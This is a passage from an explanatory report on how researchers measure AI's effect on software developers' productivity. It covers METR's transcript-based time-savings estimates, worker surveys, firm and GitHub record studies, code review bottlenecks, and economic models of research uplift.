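Deng checked GPT-5's estimates against 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own sessions would have taken by hand, and one estimated another eight from the resulting code changes and issue descriptions alone. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and the correlation between them was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. This means GPT-5 generally gave longer estimates for bigger jobs, but the correlation would be just as high if it had doubled every estimate. GPT-5's estimate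 was the longer one in most of the 34 cases. The human estimates were guesses too, since nobody had redone the work by hand.

| Person | Time savings factor | Average number of main agents running at once | Hours a day using Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6x | 2.32 | 11.3 |
| B | 6.3x | 1.52 | 4.1 |
| C | 5.1x | 1.40 | 3.9 |
| D | 3.9x | 1.17 | 2.0 |
| E | 3.3x | 1.19 | 3.0 |
| F | 3.2x | 1.26 | 3.2 |
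| G | 2.1x | 1.05 | 1.3 |

The study's headline range, about 1.5x to 13x, is wider than the range in the table because it allows for chance. Deng repeatedly drew random samples of each person's days and recalculated the factor, which shows how much it depends on a few unusually good or bad days.

### Running several agents at once

Person A had by far the highest factor and ran the most agents at once, often keeping more than ten terminal sessions open and moving between projects. Detailed plans and instructions for checking the results sometimes let an agent work alone for one to three hours or more while Person A started other agents.

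Across the seven people, days with more agents running tended to have higher factors. Deng thinks that running several agents at once may substantially increase the time saved, but the data can't establish this, since people may start more agents on days when their work suits agents. If running more agents does help, METR's trials could have missed some of AI's benefit, because METR randomized and timed one task at a time. Deng recommends that future trials let developers work on several tasks at once, or give them tasks large enough to divide among agents.

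A's result also shows how much time savings can differ from productivity in the ordinary sense. If the 11.3 hours a day in the table are the hours Deng used to calculate the factor, A was producing the equivalent of roughly 130 hours of manual work a day. A's mean and median factors were fairly close, so a few extreme sessions do not explain this. The highest factor for a single session was 196x, when A typed two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification. GPT-5 estimated that this would have taken 785 minutes by hand, or about 13 hours, which few people would spend on such a comparison.

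### Why the factor is a "soft upper bound"

Deng believes that the staff's true productivity gain was substantially lower than the time savings factor. One reason is that people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In the validation sample, one person judged that 3.5 of 8 code changes were work of this kind. Those changes made up about 47% of the time that person's tasks would have taken without AI. If they were worthless, a factor of 4x would fall to about 2.1x, because only 53% of the output would count. They were presumably worth something, so the right figure in such a case would be between 2.1x and 4x.

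GPT-5 also tended to overestimate the time needed without AI. It usually counted a session as successful if the person ended it without complaining. It judged each transcript separately, so it could count the same work twice if someone gave up on one session and tried again in another. It estimated how long a generic experienced engineer would take, but METR's staff are probably faster at the work they specialize in.

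For a few days, Deng asked several staff members how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's tasks. Every answer was below the estimate from the transcripts, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. In METR's first trial, developers' own estimates had been too optimistic. The staff's answers could also be too high, even though they were lower than the transcript estimate.

The factor also covers only work done with Claude Code. In Deng's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with a factor of 4x and four hours in meetings, where AI saves no time. Without AI, the same work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours instead of 8, so the overall factor is 2.5x.

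The bound is "soft" because the true gain could exceed it if someone saves even more time by using AI for non-coding work, which the transcripts leave out. Deng thinks this is unlikely for METR's staff.

### Speed gain and value gain

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), published on 8 May, explains why time savings can be much larger than the gain in what a person achieves. AI makes some tasks cheaper than others, so people change what they do. The note distinguishes three measures:

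- Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work a person would have done without it.
- Uplift on new tasks is how much longer the work a person now does would have taken without AI.
- Uplift in value is how much more a person's work is worth with AI than without it.

If a programmer spends four hours a day coding and four hours on other work, and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the same work takes 0.4 + 4 = 4.4 hours instead of 8. She finishes it about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, she would finish only twice as fast.

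She now has 3.6 hours to spare. If she spends them having AI build small tools that would take ten times as long by hand, or 36 hours, her whole day's work would have taken 8 + 36 = 44 hours without AI. Her uplift on new tasks is then 44 / 8 = 5.5x. But if the tools make her day's work only 10% more valuable, her value gain is 1.1x.

METR argues that, under some simplifying assumptions, uplift in value lies between the other two measures. With AI, the programmer could do 1.8 times as much of her old work each day. If she does something else instead, it should be worth at least as much, so her value gain should be at least 1.8x. Before AI, she could have done her new mix of work at 1/5.5 of her current pace. She preferred the old mix, so a day of it must have been worth at least 1/5.5 as much as a day of her work now, and her value gain can't exceed 5.5x.

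The 1.1x in the example breaks this rule because the programmer did not have 1.8 times as much useful work to do. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) shows that the rule holds if doubling the amount of every task doubles the total value. A maintainer who has already fixed the important bugs gains less from fixing more. The rule also requires people to choose the most valuable work and to know how much AI helps with each task, which the developers in METR's first trial did not know.

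METR gives two examples of an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and pull requests. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. In the first example, a document and a pull request each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time for a pull request. In the second, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI.

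| Measure | Pull requests 2 times as fast | Pull requests 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Uplift in value | +41% | +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

For small changes in speed, the three measures are close enough that the choice hardly matters. They diverge as AI gets faster at some tasks and not others, so surveys that don't specify a measure become less informative.

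METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy. Cunningham and Whitfill give the example of personal apps, which one of them began building with Claude Code once it could produce a working one in a single attempt. Building an app took minutes instead of months, which could feel like an enormous gain. But he had built almost no such apps before, which suggests they were not worth much to him.

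His earlier choice shows only that an app was worth less to him than the months it would have taken to build. If a tool takes 30 hours to build by hand and one hour with AI, and a developer would build it only with AI, it is probably worth between 1 and 30 hours of her time. Her net gain is therefore between 0 and 29 hours, but the time savings method counts all 29. Some Cadillac tasks may be valuable work that previously took slightly too long to be worth doing.

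The same problem affects estimates for the whole economy. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) of Anthropic estimated that the company's Claude chatbot raises productivity by roughly 17%. They based this on estimates that people use Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. METR thinks the result is probably too high because people ask Claude for help with the parts of their work that suit it. Claude may translate a paragraph five times as fast as a person without speeding up everything in the official job category of translation by as much.

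### What 349 technical workers reported

METR's *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026), published on 11 May, tried to separate speed from value by asking about both. METR ran the survey from February to April. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years but using coding agents for only seven months.

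One question was about speed, meaning how much less time tasks took with AI. METR asked about value in three ways:

- How many months would it have taken you, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, with the same skills but no AI, would your team need to replace you?
- What fraction of the value of your work would you have delivered without AI?

METR told respondents to think of value as whatever they, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

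The median speed gain was 3x, and the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Respondents also answered one of the value questions for the previous year and gave a forecast for the next. The medians were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027.

METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value was not wider. It had imagined, for example, an academic who spends four hours a week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. That alone would give a speed gain of 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9x, even if the website contributed little to the academic's research.

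METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the answers to two of its value questions. To be consistent, someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that she would have delivered half the value without it. METR also expected the "copies" question to produce higher numbers, because several people lose time coordinating with one another, but it saw no clear sign of this. The difference between 1.4x and 2x therefore partly reflects how people interpret the questions.

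METR also asked what respondents would give up to keep using AI. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep it for that month, which seems broadly consistent with a large benefit. But METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the salaries from respondents' employers and locations, and some respondents offered more than their whole estimated wage. Employees also have little reason to pay for a benefit that goes mainly to their employer. METR suggests that a future survey should actually take away some respondents' AI access for a month, to give them a reason to answer carefully.

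### Who answered

METR found participants through GitHub, academic directories, its own contacts and the social network X. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, but the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their networks. It paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each.

With so few people responding, a modest difference in willingness to answer can greatly change the result. Suppose AI makes 30% of the people METR emails 3x as productive and the other 70% 1.2x as productive. The true median is 1.2x. If 3.75% of the first group and 1.25% of the second group respond, the overall response rate is 2%, but the first group makes up 56% of the respondents. The survey's median would be 3x, even if everyone answered truthfully.

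METR does not know how selection affected the survey's results. People with strong views on AI, whether enthusiastic or skeptical, may have been more likely to respond. If enthusiasts were overrepresented, the survey had the opposite problem from the second trial, which had trouble recruiting them. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and people who used AI more reported larger gains.

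METR removed 10 of the 359 responses because they contained too many contradictions or impossible answers, such as work activities that added up to far more than 100% of a person's time. Only about a third of respondents gave answers with no warning signs. Most of the main results did not depend on how strictly METR filtered the responses, but the median speed gain could change with the cutoff.

### How far to trust the answers

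METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have corrected their estimates for what METR had learned about overconfidence, or corrected them too much. Their work may also suit AI less well. METR leans weakly toward the first explanation. The seven people in the transcript study also came from METR's staff, and their time savings factors reached 11.6x. Large time savings and modest value gains are compatible if the staff spent much of the saved time on low-value tasks.

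METR also examined the seven respondents who reported a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. METR could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two more described feats that METR doubted agents could perform. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR suspected that the agents increased the quantity of the work more than its value. METR had too little information to judge the last two. These seven gave the most extreme answers, so their cases are weak evidence about the typical respondent.

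In early 2025, developers overestimated AI's effect on completion time by about 40 percentage points. It isn't clear how to apply that error to later surveys. One could add 40 points to the reported change in completion time or divide the reported speedup factor by about 1.5.

| Reported speed gain | Corrected by 40 points | Corrected by a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.1x | 1.3x |
| 3x | 1.4x | 2x |
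| 10x | 2x | 6.7x |

Both methods reproduce the error in the first trial, but they give very different results for large claims. Both may be unsuited to the tools of 2026. A developer can easily miss that AI has added 20 minutes to a two-hour task, but she is less likely to be wrong about whether it saved time when an agent finishes a week's work overnight. However, few developers in 2026 would have a recent memory of doing such a project by hand.

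The respondents' median recollection for 2025, 1.3x, is close to what developers in the first trial believed at the time, and those developers had in fact become slower. Survey respondents did different work, so their belief could still have been right. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates how much results might vary if someone repeated the first trial in other settings. If AI's effect varied as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, 95% of the results would fall between a 55% reduction in completion time and a 193% increase. Such variation could explain why some people outside the trial reported large gains, but not why developers in the trial misjudged their own speed.

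Surveys of other groups also produce inconsistent results. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries how AI had affected their companies over the previous three years. Nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment. This is compatible with METR's survey because programmers are a small part of most companies and coding agents were new for most of that period. Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks may also help explain why workers feel far more productive while national statistics show little change.

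Even survey answers about hours saved can change abruptly. The software company Atlassian found that the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The tools improved over that year, so the drop more likely reflects a change in who responded or in what they counted as time saved than a real fall of that size.

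Better surveys could remove some of these errors. METR recommends asking about value, giving more precise response options, and surveying managers or productivity researchers, who may judge employees' gains more objectively than the employees do. It also wants to survey the same people again to compare their forecasts with their later reports. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which questions an Anthropic staff survey, favors surveying people who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means, ideally through a third party.

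Anthropic's internal surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were also small. Each had fewer than 20 respondents, so one answer could shift a percentage by more than five points. METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

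## What company and repository records showed in 2026

Companies and code-hosting sites already keep detailed records of developers' work, so researchers can study people who would never agree to give up AI. Three studies used such records in 2026. One covered hundreds of companies, another covered public projects on GitHub, and the third followed a single company whose management had ordered developers to double their output. In all three, developers produced more code after they started using AI. Two of the studies also measured the output of finished software, which grew much less.

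### Comparing changes instead of levels

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are working on. The August version covers about 300 million events, including code changes, finished tasks and meetings, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The records also show when each firm adopted AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions in a chat, and when it adopted coding agents.

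A firm's output may rise after it adopts AI for other reasons, such as a general recovery in the industry. Firms with AI may also have been more productive than firms without it all along. Difference-in-differences is a method that handles both problems by comparing changes:

effect of AI = change at firms that adopted AI − change over the same period at firms that had not

Suppose one firm submits 100 pull requests a week before it adopts AI and 130 afterwards, a rise of 30%. Over the same months, a larger firm without AI goes from 200 to 220, a rise of 10%. The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two rises, 20 percentage points. The firms' sizes do not affect the estimate, because the method compares each firm with its own past.

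The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the first firm would also have grown by 10% if it had not adopted AI. Researchers cannot observe this, but they can check whether the two firms grew at the same rate beforehand. Even if they did, the first firm might also have changed something else in the month it adopted AI.

Firms adopt AI at different times, so one that adopts in 2026 can serve as a comparison for one that adopted in 2025. Economists call this a staggered design. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depends partly on how long a firm's security checks, legal approval and pilot tests take, which plausibly has little to do with how fast its output would have grown without AI.

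Staggered designs can go wrong if AI's effect increases over time. In this example, one firm adopts AI in month 2 and the other in month 3:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| Late adopter | 100 | 100 | 120 |

Both firms gain 20 between months 2 and 3. A researcher who uses the early adopter as the comparison for the late one would conclude that AI did nothing for the late adopter. Newer methods avoid this error by comparing adopters only with firms or people who have not yet adopted AI.

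### How much more code developers produced

Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, engineers added 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and submitted 23% more pull requests. After firms adopted assistants, the increases were 12%, 9% and 5%, and only the increase in commits was statistically significant. These are averages for whole firms, including engineers who did not use the tools. For example, if half of a firm's engineers used agents and produced 60% more code, the firm's output would rise by only 30%.

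In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found much larger increases among individual developers. They used Microsoft's data on who used GitHub Copilot, and traces that agents leave in public projects, to find out when more than 100,000 developers adopted AI tools. One such trace is CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Claude Code. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier, because developers from the same year might have been using AI without leaving a trace, which would have hidden some of its effect.

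Autocomplete raised weekly commits by about 40%. Adding agents that a developer supervises brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

Demirer and colleagues produced these figures by averaging each developer's percentage change, so small contributors count as much as large ones. The figures therefore do not mean that the total amount of work nearly tripled. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. Less active developers did gain more in the study, and the typical adopter of agents had been making only two or three public commits a week.

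The third study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), had a more controlled setting. It covered 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and did not limit their use.

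Developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers active in both periods increased their output by a factor of 2.15, so staff turnover does not explain the rise. Spending on Claude Code rose much faster, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

He and colleagues estimated how much of the increase came from each developer's own use of AI:

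log Y = a + c + b·AI + k·log(1 + U) + error

Y is the number of pull requests a developer submitted that month. The constant a differs for each developer and represents her usual productivity. The constant c differs for each month and accounts for anything that affected everyone, such as a holiday or a company-wide policy. AI is 1 in months when she used AI and 0 otherwise, and U is the number of AI-written lines she had accumulated by the previous month.

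The coefficient b was 0.11, meaning that output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI. By April 2026, accumulated use had added another 0.27 on the logarithmic scale. The total of 0.38 corresponds to a factor of 1.46, the study's main estimate. The effect of accumulated use is less certain, because developers who produce a lot of code also accumulate more AI-written lines.

The rest of the doubling came in months when output rose among both users and non-users of AI. Some of it may still be due to AI, for example through automated reviewers that served everyone. He and colleagues therefore put AI's effect on the company's output between about 1.5x and 2.09x. Even the lower figure depends on the method. When they estimated one average effect instead of a growing one, they found a 22% increase. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave 14%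 and 18%, and neither was significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate the gain because they attribute most of the steep rise in early 2026 to changes over time that affected users and non-users alike.

Output roughly tripled among the quarter of developers who used AI most, rose by between 5% and 26% among average users, and did not rise among light users. Output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a result that could be due to chance. This fits the slowdown in METR's first trial, which used old repositories.

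### From code to finished software

Demirer and colleagues measured output at six stages, from lines of code to releases, which are packaged versions of a program that other people can use. The table shows how much output grew at each stage for developers who adopted all three types of AI tool.

| Output per developer | Compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
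| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

The rise in releases was measured in a smaller group than the other results. A percentage change can't be calculated from zero, so the researchers had to exclude most developers because they had published no releases in the weeks before adopting AI. The estimate leaves out people who published their first program because AI had made it possible, and part of the drop between commits and releases may reflect the change in who was counted.

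The increase in new apps also did not lead to more use. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and slightly on Google Play, and has changed little on the software site SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not increase on any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The new apps may be worse than earlier ones, or people may need more time to find them. The figures exclude software that companies build for their own use.

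Chen and Stratton measured finished work inside companies by counting resolved issues in Jira, a task-tracking program. An issue counts as resolved once the code is in use. After firms adopted agents, the number of resolved issues rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%. To test whether firms were resolving larger issues instead of more of them, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change. They also found no significant effect on employment.

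By November, a revision of the paper covered 655 firms and ran to August 2026, according to Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. In that version, agents increased lines of code by 44%, pull requests by 36% and resolved issues by 14%, though the last figure was only borderline significant. The 14% is higher than the maximum in the earlier August version. Agents may have become more useful in the added months, but the set of firms also changed. The gain in resolved issues was still less than half the gain in pull requests.

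### How review becomes a bottleneck

Someone has to check code, combine it with other people's work and decide when to release it. If AI speeds up only the writing, these later steps limit how much software comes out. Demirer and colleagues describe each step with a standard formula from economics:

growth in output = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

A is the factor by which material arriving from the previous step increases, and θ is how strongly output initially depends on that material. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra material can make up for a shortage of human effort. The formula assumes that human effort at the later step stays the same.

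The researchers estimate that σ is about 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. The table compares this with a σ of 1, using an illustrative θ of 0.5.

| Code arriving | Output if σ = 0.25 | Output if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.21x | 1.41x |
| 10x | 1.26x | 3.16x |
| Unlimited | 1.26x | Unlimited |

With σ at 0.25, doubling the amount of code achieves most of the possible gain, and even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. The real limit may be higher, because developers who save time writing code can spend some of it on the later steps.

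For example, a team's code reviewers might have 50 hours a week and need half an hour for each change. They could review 100 changes a week, and the developers write 90. If AI increased the number of changes by 30%, to 117, the reviewers could still approve only 100. The team would ship 11% more, and 17 changes would be left waiting at the end of the first week. If AI-written changes took 36 minutes to review instead of 30, the reviewers could handle only 83, and the team would ship less than it did before.

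Chen and Stratton found signs of both problems. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Review times rose by 49% and requests for revisions almost doubled, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. Woodruff writes that, in the November version, the time from submission to approval rose by 56%. Changes waited longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took longer.

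Firms responded by moving people from writing code to reviewing it. The November version estimates that coding labor fell by 23% and review labor rose by 43%. Hiring more reviewers may not help much, because 83% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which suggests that reviewers were catching many of the additional mistakes. Woodruff cautions that firms paying for this kind of analysis are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports don't measure outages.

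The company in He and colleagues' study dealt with the same pressure differently, by relying increasingly on AI reviewers and eventually approving some changes automatically. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
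| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

By a rough calculation, nine times as many pull requests received no human review. Among pull requests that received a reviewer's written comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the volume grew.

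The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, so the company's code quality did not suddenly collapse. But because developers submitted far more pull requests, the number of reversals per developer grew by about 40%. Developers also submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixed old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced, though developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature. Counts of reversals and quick fixes also miss code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

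Human review therefore held back output at the firms in Chen and Stratton's data, whereas the company that had ordered a doubling merged more code with less human checking. Woodruff reports a simulation from the November paper in which software output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341%. Woodruff worries that such figures will tempt managers to approve code that nobody understands, since approval times would fall just as they would if review had really improved.

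### What else could explain the gains

None of the three studies assigned AI at random, and people may start using it just when they are about to produce more anyway, for example because they are starting a large project. Demirer and colleagues allowed for this by choosing comparison developers who had submitted a pull request on the matching date. They also ran the same analysis on two tools without AI, a paid GitHub plan and a common way of packaging software, and found very small effects. If busy periods alone explained the results, those tools should also have shown large effects.

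Demirer and colleagues' estimates may still be somewhat exaggerated. They found that Copilot's autocomplete increased commits by about 40%, while Cui and colleagues' randomized experiments with the same tool found a 14% increase. The randomized experiments had a wide margin of error and covered employees of large companies, so both results may be right for their own groups. But Demirer and colleagues' method has not been shown to reproduce the experimental result, and no similar experiment exists to compare with their much larger estimates for agents.

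At the company He and colleagues studied, developers who adopted AI early were far more productive than other developers before they adopted it. Comparing each developer with her own past removes this difference. Adopters' output also showed no upward trend before they started. However, the most eager developers might have changed their habits the same month they started using AI, and researchers could not separate the effects of the two changes using the records.

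Counts of output also lack a safeguard that METR's trials had, a list of tasks written in advance. Developers told to double their pull requests could divide their work into smaller ones. In the data from He and colleagues, however, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. But AI may write longer code for the same purpose, so larger pull requests do not necessarily accomplish more.

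The order to double output could also have changed developers' behavior independently of AI. Developers who did not use AI faced the same target, so any response they shared with AI users cancels out in the comparison. It does not cancel out if the people most determined to reach the target also used AI the most. Longer hours explain little of the gain. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which He and colleagues estimate accounts for at most a fifth of the gain, and activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

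The company also had an unlimited AI budget and many new repositories, which made it unusually favorable for AI. He and colleagues consider their result closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

### What records and trials can each measure

METR's trials timed single tasks, while company records cover nearly everything developers submit. That includes tasks they would have held back from a trial, work they would not have attempted without AI, and the output of several agents running at once. The records also track developers for long enough to show whether gains grow with practice. METR counted the time developers spent revising their work after review, but not the time their colleagues spent reviewing it, so its trials could not have detected the bottleneck in code review.

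The records cannot show how much faster AI makes a given task. A 23% increase in pull requests, for example, might come from quicker work, longer hours or a switch to easier tasks. METR assigned AI at random, so it could attribute a difference in completion time to AI with fewer assumptions, at least for the tasks that developers submitted and finished.

The spread of AI also weakens studies based on records, because they still need people who work without it. He and colleagues found that only 36 developers at the company had any month without recorded AI use after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Of the 113 developers they had classified as never using AI, 36 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labeled as AI-made. Demirer and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing developers who adopted agents in 2025 with developers from a year earlier, before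 these agents were available. That method will stop working too, because a repeat of the study with people who adopted in late 2026 would have to compare them with developers in late 2025, when many were already using agents.

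## Late 2026: comparing AI models and assessing a laboratory

People who work without AI are becoming harder to find, but researchers can still compare people who use different AI models. METR piloted an experiment of this kind in November 2026. That month it also published an assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The assessment relied on the company's internal data and staff interviews instead of a trial.

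### The November pilot

Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud of METR gave every participant the same task of making a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on new data. Each participant worked with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, chosen at random, and had eight hours of active working time.

METR measured how long people using Fable 5 needed to match what people using Opus 4.6 had achieved in eight hours. They needed about 4.4 hours, a speedup of about 1.8x (8 ÷ 4.4). METR published the result as a research note, a format for unpolished work that gets less review than its main publications.

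This design largely avoids the refusals that Becker and colleagues blamed for the second trial's unreliable data, because a participant who gets Opus 4.6 can still use AI and gives up only whatever advantage the other model has. Refusals could return if METR compared models several generations apart, because people might find the older one too frustrating to use.

Speeding up a training script is much closer to the work of an AI laboratory than writing the toy web server in Peng and colleagues' experiment. It is also easy to score, since a computer can time the script, and that may make it an unusually good task for AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes other METR results from November, in which models did worse on tasks that required judgment than on coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,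 and its staff found none of the designs useful. Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.6 could be smaller on work like that.

The speedup factor can also depend on the target. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 make the script twice as fast after 2 hours and three times as fast after 8, while people with Fable 5 reach those targets after 1.5 and 4.4 hours. The factor is 1.3x for the first target and 1.8x for the second. If people with Fable 5 went on to make the script five times as fast, and nobody with Opus 4.6 ever did, no factor could express the difference.

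METR counted only the time a person spent actively working, so a model that works alone for longer could look faster even if the person got the finished script no sooner.

### From one model's gain to the gain from AI

The pilot's 1.8x is compatible with very different gains over working without AI. The next table shows three possibilities.

| If the task took this long without AI | Speedup factor with Opus 4.6 | Speedup factor with Fable 5 |
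|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.75x | 1.4x |
| 8 hours | 1x | 1.8x |
| 40 hours | 5x | 9.1x |

Fable 5 is 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 in every row, although in the first row Opus 4.6 slows people down.

METR could repeat the experiment with each new model and multiply the results:

(time without AI ÷ time with model A) × (time with model A ÷ time with model B) = time without AI ÷ time with model B

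The time with model A cancels out only if it is the same in both experiments, so both would need the same task, the same target, and similar people using model A in a similar way. If the second group had another year's practice with coding agents, they would need less time with model A than the first group did. Multiplying the two factors would leave out the gain from that practice.

Keeping the same task for long is difficult, because a job that takes eight hours with one model may take ten minutes with a later one. METR would then have to switch to a harder task, and the earlier models might have helped more or less with that task than with the old one.

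Measuring the first factor in the chain also requires people to work without AI. METR can't use the 0.84x from its first trial here, because it came from other tasks and from models older than Opus 4.6. METR would need a new group of people willing to do a single task without AI, which may be easier to arrange than having people do half their tasks without it for months.

Errors grow along the chain as well. Suppose METR compares four pairs of models and finds a 1.5x gain each time, with an interval from 1.2x to 1.9x. Multiplied together, the gains come to 5.1x. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the interval for the product runs from about 3.2x to 7.9x. But a consistent bias compounds, so if easily scored tasks exaggerate each gain by 10%, the product is 46% too high.

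### What eight times as much code implies

Even a reliable chain of experiments would show AI's effect only on the tasks in it. METR also wants to know how much faster AI makes a laboratory's research as a whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

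In July, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argued that the figure nevertheless implies a researcher uplift of more than 2x. An uplift of 2x would mean that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast. Kwa began with a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

Y = C^β × R^(1−β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, and R is the amount of other work, such as planning experiments and writing up results. The exponent β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumed that AI speeds up only coding. In this model, researchers then keep dividing their time as before, so R stays the same. If code output rises by a factor M, the uplift is:

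U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83x.

Kwa set β to 0.5 because that was roughly the median of what colleagues and others thought reasonable, and noted that a fuller analysis should vary it. The uplift would be 1.9x if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding and 4.3x if they had spent 70%. It reaches 2x when β is one third.

Cobb-Douglas also fixes σ, the elasticity of substitution from Demirer and colleagues' model, at 1. Kwa tried other values with a more general formula:

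U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)), where M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

Here g is how much more code a researcher produces in an hour of coding. Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but Kwa could calculate it from M for each value of σ.

| σ | Code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
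| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift hardly changes with σ because two effects nearly cancel. When σ is low, extra code adds little unless other work keeps up, so researchers spend less time coding. An eightfold rise in code then requires AI to have made coding enormously faster, which frees many hours for the other work. When σ is high, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller gain per hour is enough to explain the same rise.

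Kwa calls this cancellation a coincidence. It works best when M is close to e² (about 7.4), as 8 happens to be. If code output had risen 20-fold, the formula would give an uplift of 3.4x for a σ of 0.5 and 4.5x for a σ of 1.

Kwa considers values of σ below 0.5 unlikely, because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than a few percent of their time coding. This argument assumes that they divide their time in the way that produces the most research. If they kept spending half their time coding because they enjoyed it, a σ of 0.5 would give an uplift of only 1.8x. At a σ of 0.25, the value Demirer and colleagues estimated for software production, the uplift would be 1.26x.

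Kwa also considered that AI may speed up unimportant code much more than important code. In this version, the speedup for important code is the cube root of the speedup for unimportant code, so if AI speeds up unimportant code 27x, it speeds up important code only 3x. The uplift falls to between 2.33x and 2.66x, depending on how much coding time went to unimportant code before AI.

### Why the uplift could be below 2x

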